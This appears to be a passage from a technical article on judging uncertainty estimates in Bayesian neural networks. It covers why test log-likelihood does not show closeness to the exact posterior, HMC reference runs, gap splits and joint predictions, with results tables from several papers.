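| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model gives the better forecast overall? | Test log-likelihood after refitting the noise level or temperature | RMSE or accuracy, and the score before refitting |
| Does the ranking depend on a few extreme misses? | CRPS or interval score | Log-likelihood |
| Do the 95% intervals contain 95% of the answers? | Coverage, at several levels | Average width and number of test cases |
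| Is the whole predictive distribution calibrated? | PIT histogram, PCE | The PCE a calibrated model would get on as many cases |
| Do wide error bars go with large errors? | ENCE | How much the predicted widths vary |
| Are the intervals right for each input? | Coverage per input over simulated data sets | How the simulated truth was built |
| Does a classifier's confidence match its accuracy? | ECE or V-ECE | Estimator, bins, accuracy and log-likelihood |

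## Judging claims about epistemic uncertainty and the Bayesian posterior

Papers on Bayesian neural networks also cite a higher test log-likelihood as evidence that a method comes closer to the exact posterior or estimates epistemic uncertainty better. Neither claim follows from a higher score, even when the gain is far larger than chance would produce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to identify the right model, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data.

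Suppose two models both predict a house price of 22 with a variance of 9. In model A, all 9 units are noise. In model B, 1 unit is noise and the other 8 are disagreement among the networks sampled from the posterior. If both predictive distributions are Gaussian, they are identical, so the models get the same log-likelihood whatever the actual price is. More data from similar districts would shrink B's variance towards 1 and leave A's at 9. Someone deciding whether to collect that data needs to know which model is right.

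### A poor approximation with the better score

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods on problems small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to provide a trustworthy reference. HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. It simulates the slide in small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. If it runs long enough, it samples from the exact posterior.

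In one problem, the target was 0.1x³ plus noise. The training inputs lay between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, while the test inputs covered the whole range from −4 to 4. Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) and HMC predicted the same mean, but PBP had a test log-likelihood of −0.25 and HMC −0.42. HMC's error bars widened in the gap because many functions fit the data on both sides but differ in between. The true curve stays within 0.1 of zero there, so PBP's narrow error bars happened to put more density on the test targets.

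In the other regression problem, the variation in the data matched the uncertainty that the prior implied. The training inputs were again sparse in the middle, but the curve now rose and fell there.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| HMC (reference) | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
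| Black-box α-divergence | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
| MC dropout | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| PBP | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

The reference now scores near the top. Stochastic gradient HMC, a version that needs less computation because it uses a small batch of data at each step, is ahead by less than either method's error bar. PBP, which beat the reference on the cubic curve, ranks last of the eleven. Even here, the ranking is only a rough guide to how close each method is to the reference. The ensemble scores below black-box α-divergence, although its RMSE (0.90) is much closer to the reference's (0.85) than black-box α-divergence's is (1.86).

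Yao and colleagues conclude that measures such as test log-likelihood "conflate issues of model selection with those of inference". An accurate posterior can score low because the prior or the network was wrong for the data. They suggest testing inference methods on synthetic data for which the reference posterior is known to be calibrated, which is not known for Boston Housing. On such synthetic data, a higher score is a reasonable sign of a closer approximation.

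### Why the exact posterior can lose

Deshpande and colleagues list sixteen papers that use test log-likelihood to judge approximations to a posterior, including the one that introduced the UCI protocol. Their counterexamples use simple linear regression. They drew 100 cases in which y equals x plus noise, with a noise variance that rises with x, and fitted a Bayesian linear model that wrongly assumes a constant noise variance of 1.

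The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope of [0.63, 1.07], so an analyst would conclude that x and y are related. A simple Gaussian approximation was almost indistinguishable from that posterior. Deshpande and colleagues then inflated the approximation's variance step by step, and the test log-likelihood rose at each step. The version with the highest test log-likelihood had an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an analyst who chose it would no longer conclude that x and y are related.

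The real noise variance averages about 1.8, but the model's noise variance is only 1. Inflating the uncertainty about the line to match the wide interval raises the average predictive variance from about 1.03 to 1.68, which is nearly right. The excess uncertainty about the slope makes up for the missing noise variance, so the log-likelihood improves by roughly 0.09 nats, close to dropout's lead over PBP on Boston.

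This can also happen when no one inflates a variance on purpose. In another example, where the data followed a curve and the model was again a line, Deshpande and colleagues approximated the posterior with SWAG at five learning rates. The rate with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], against [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior. Tuning such a method on held-out log-likelihood is natural, but it risks selecting a poor approximation of the posterior.

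When data are scarce, an approximation can have a higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior even if the model is correct. With ten cases, some approximations with inflated spread did so by more than the sampling error. The exact posterior has the best expected score on average over true parameters drawn from the prior. But a single data set comes from one set of parameters, and the exact posterior need not be centred on them. In this example, the true parameters were also an unlikely draw, since only about 2.5% of the prior lies further out. Widening the approximation put more probability near them, and the score fell only once the spread became too large.

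In all three cases the score is higher when the predictions are closer to the true distribution of the data, and its calculation doesn't use the exact posterior. The score would track closeness to the exact posterior only if the exact posterior's predictions nearly matched the true distribution. They do with a correct model and unlimited data, but then the posterior has shrunk to a point and there is little left to approximate.

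### When only the predictions matter

A user who wants good predictions may reasonably not care how closely a method approximates the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues accept that the usual arguments for the exact posterior assume a correct model, which nobody has in practice, and that test log-likelihood can be a compelling measure for prediction. A neural network's individual weights rarely mean anything to its user, so a wrong distribution over them does no harm if the forecasts are good.

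The reply holds when future cases come from the same source as the test cases and each prediction is used on its own. It fails when an analyst interprets the parameters, as with the slope above, when inputs are unlike the training data, or when a decision depends on several predictions at once. It also doesn't support a paper's claim that its method approximates the posterior better, since that claim requires a comparison with a posterior.

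Deshpande and colleagues suggest several ways to check how well a method approximates the Bayesian posterior. One is to use a model simple enough that its posterior can be computed exactly. Another is simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the method's credible intervals contain the parameters as often as they should. The most direct is to run a slow sampler for a very long time and use its output as the reference.

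### Long sampling runs on CIFAR

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, running on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set of 40,960 images. They ran three independent chains of 290 samples, about 61 million passes over the data in total, and discarded the first 50 samples from each chain.

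They compared methods that need less compute with this reference, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC pick the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0.115 means the method and HMC put an average of 11.5% of the probability on different classes. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined.

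| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
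| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

Accuracies are lower than in most CIFAR tables because the networks are small and trained without random flips and crops. On the clean test images, accurate inference coincided with good scores. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ahead of the 50-network ensemble. It also did better than most other methods on five UCI datasets.

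However, the agreement is loose. The preconditioned sampler was a percentage point less accurate than the deep ensemble, yet its probabilities were slightly closer to HMC's. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, while HMC was underconfident. On images corrupted with blur, noise and so on, HMC was the least accurate method in the table, no better than a single ordinary network, so ranking methods by their scores on these images would put the most faithful posterior last.

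Deep ensembles did not originate as a Bayesian method, but they came closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference did. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles also beat two of the samplers on total variation for CIFAR-10, but in their table the ensemble is slightly worse, at 0.115 against 0.110 and 0.109. A NeurIPS 2021 competition ranked entries by how well their predictions matched those of long HMC runs.

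The HMC reference also has limits. No test can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether separate chains gave similar predictions. About 91% of the CIFAR-10 class probabilities passed the usual threshold, but some individual weights clearly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found that the chains agreed on 90% of CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% of images in some other data sets. On certain corruptions, the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8%. The HMC runs are therefore a fair reference for ordinary test images but a much weaker one for unfamiliar inputs.

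The exact posterior also depends on the prior. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober et al., 2021) kept the sampler fixed and changed the prior over the weights. In fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian gave lower test error and NLL in nearly every setting. A table that compares one method under a Gaussian prior with another under a different prior therefore can't show which method does better inference.

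Their paper also discusses a case in which researchers improve the score by abandoning the posterior. Raising the posterior to a power 1/T, with T below 1, concentrates it on the most probable weights. This "cold" posterior counts the data more than once, which violates Bayes' rule, but it often predicts better. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to data augmentation, and found no benefit from cooling for a text classifier. Fortuin and colleagues eliminated the effect in fully connected networks by using heavy-tailed priors, but priors that improved their ResNets made it slightly stronger. Whatever the cause, a higher score at T = 0.1 isn't evidence of a better approximation to the posterior at T = 1.

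### Inputs between the training data

Random splits mostly test interpolation, since nearly every test case has close neighbours in the training set. Epistemic uncertainty matters most where there are no such neighbours. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, built the UCI "gap" splits to test uncertainty in those regions. They sort the cases by one input variable, take the middle third as the test set and train on the rest. They repeat this for every input variable, which gives one split per input.

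The table shows test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer. Both versions of the Laplace approximation use the same Gaussian over the weights. The linearised version predicts with a linear approximation of the network around the trained weights, while the sampled version predicts with the network itself, using weights drawn from the Gaussian.

| Method | Naval, standard | Naval, gap | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Power, standard | Power, gap |
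| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 5.75 | −885.51 | −1.02 | −67.81 | −2.82 | −2.84 |
| Mean-field variational | 6.04 | −1,961.52 | −0.75 | −42.43 | −2.82 | −2.88 |
| Full-covariance variational | 3.37 | 2.18 | −1.76 | −9.22 | −2.88 | −2.88 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −15.66 | −0.82 | −6.49 | −2.83 | −2.89 |
| Sampled Laplace | 3.19 | 2.20 | −2.77 | −14.08 | −3.41 | −3.45 |

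On Power, the gap makes almost no difference. On Naval, the test log-likelihood of mean-field variational inference falls from 6.04 on the standard splits to −1,961.52 on the gap splits, which corresponds to typical errors of more than 60 predicted standard deviations. The two methods that did worst on Naval's standard splits did best on its gap splits, so the usual table would have ranked them in the wrong order for judging epistemic uncertainty. Their wide error bars probably lowered their scores by about 3 nats on the standard splits and prevented much larger losses on the gap splits.

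Foong and colleagues describe the linearised Laplace approximation as the only method that does well on standard splits and avoids catastrophic failure on gap splits. Its score of −15.66 on Naval's gap splits is still a serious failure, although far smaller than the catastrophic ones. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) later confirmed that variational inference and ordinary training fail completely on these splits.

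Foong and colleagues show why the mean-field method struggles, starting with a simplified network. Suppose it has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Only the output weights Wᵢ are uncertain, and they are independent. If aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i and b is the constant added to the output, the variance of the prediction is

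Var[y(x)] = Σ Var[Wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

Each aᵢ is linear in x, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. A convex function cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends. If the network's uncertainty is low at two clusters of data, it must therefore be low everywhere on the line between them. For uncertainty to be high only in the gap, a change in one weight has to offset a change in another so that the function still passes through the data, and this cannot happen when the weights are independent. HMC on the same kind of network did produce wider error bars in the gap, so the approximation was at fault.

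MC dropout has a similar weakness. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments with two clusters of data in five dimensions, in which both dropout and mean-field inference were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

The thesis *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* removed the middle third of the boat speeds in the Yacht dataset from training, then scored the models on the missing speeds and on held-out cases from the remaining ones.

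| Model | Log-likelihood outside the gap | Log-likelihood in the gap | RMSE outside | RMSE in the gap | Change in epistemic uncertainty in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC dropout | −1.13 | −32.49 | 0.89 | 6.78 | −52% |
| Gaussian process | −1.76 | −1.56 | 1.89 | 1.37 | +72% |

Dropout looks better by 0.63 nats outside the gap but is worse by 31 inside it. Its predictions also became much worse there, but even with an RMSE of 6.78, error bars of a suitable constant width would have scored about −3.3. The other 29 nats of the loss come from error bars that narrowed when they should have widened, because dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by half where there was no data.

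Yacht is the extreme case among the six gap sets in the thesis. On three Boston versions, dropout scored about as well inside the gap as outside. A good score in the gap also doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty rose much there. On a Concrete version, epistemic uncertainty rose about fivefold in the gap for the thesis's own method, which scored −4.28. Dropout's uncertainty rose by only 12%, but it scored −3.71, helped by more accurate predictions. Papers that use gap splits should therefore report RMSE and the change in predicted uncertainty alongside the log-likelihood.

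### Scoring several predictions together

The usual score rates one case at a time, so it contains no information about whether a model's errors on different cases go together. Take a fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. The forecast for the first flip is 50% heads for both, which scores −0.69 whichever side comes up. The forecasts for two flips are different:

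| Two flips | Fair coin | Trick coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

Suppose a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. If two flips both come up heads, the joint forecast has a log score of −1.39 for a fair coin and −0.69 for the trick coin. The first flip reveals how the trick coin will always land, but it doesn't help predict the fair coin's next flip. The uncertainty that a flip can remove is epistemic, and it determines whether an experiment is worth running. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), by Osband, Wen and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to argue for judging models on joint predictions.

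For a method that samples T networks, the joint log-likelihood of a batch of cases is

log [ (1/T) Σₜ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wₜ) ]

The code multiplies the probabilities within each network and then averages over networks. Reversing the order would give the ordinary score. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) expresses the target as an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of τ answers, which reduces to the ordinary criterion when τ is 1.

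On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added a small extra network, the epinet, to a standard ResNet. Classification error and ordinary log-loss barely changed, but joint log-loss improved greatly. It beat that of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two of those networks. This improvement would not appear in a table that reports only accuracy and ordinary log-loss.

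In the regression experiments of *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020), the joint log-likelihood of a random batch depended almost entirely on the ordinary per-point log-likelihood, because random test points are usually too far apart for their errors to be related. For two Gaussian predictions with correlation ρ, modelling the correlation correctly gains −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats on average over treating the predictions as independent, which is 0.005 nats at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.83 at 0.9. On random batches, where correlations are usually low, a small difference in RMSE would outweigh a gain of 0.005 nats.

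*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), by Wen, Osband and colleagues, responds that accurate joint predictions guarantee effective decisions, whereas an agent with nearly perfect single predictions may still lack the information it needs to explore efficiently. Both sides can be right, because the guarantee concerns what a joint score measures in principle, and the objection is that a benchmark with badly chosen batches will hardly measure it.

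Wang and colleagues instead chose batches of five points that were strongly correlated under a reference model. They replaced every method's means and variances with the reference's, so that only the predicted correlations could affect the score. Each method served as the reference in turn. On eight UCI datasets, with ranks from 0 (best) to 6, the average rank was 1.82 for HMC, 1.91 for deep ensembles and 2.02 for a Gaussian process. Bayes by Backprop averaged 4.36 and MC dropout 4.73, the worst of the seven, even though dropout did well on ordinary log-likelihood.

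*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict pairs of answers to the same input, instead of scoring different inputs together. If the first answer would help the model predict the second, some of its uncertainty was ignorance rather than noise. The method needs two independent answers per input, which the standard CIFAR labels don't provide.

Active learning tests the correlations by using them to choose training data. Wang and colleagues began by training on 20% of each UCI set and let each method add cases, 1% at a time, until it reached 30%. Each method chose the cases that would be most informative about the known test inputs. One fixed model made all the predictions, so differences in the results came only from the choice of data. HMC, deep ensembles and the Gaussian process were again among the best, and the variational methods and dropout did less well. On synthetic data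 with known correlations, methods that estimated the correlations more accurately tended to do better at this task (correlation 0.76). There was no such link when methods chose the cases with the largest predictive variance, as in the original UCI paper's active learning experiment, partly because that rule favours extreme inputs at the edge of the data. The experiment requires retraining the models at every step, so Wang and colleagues recommend the corrected joint score for routine use.
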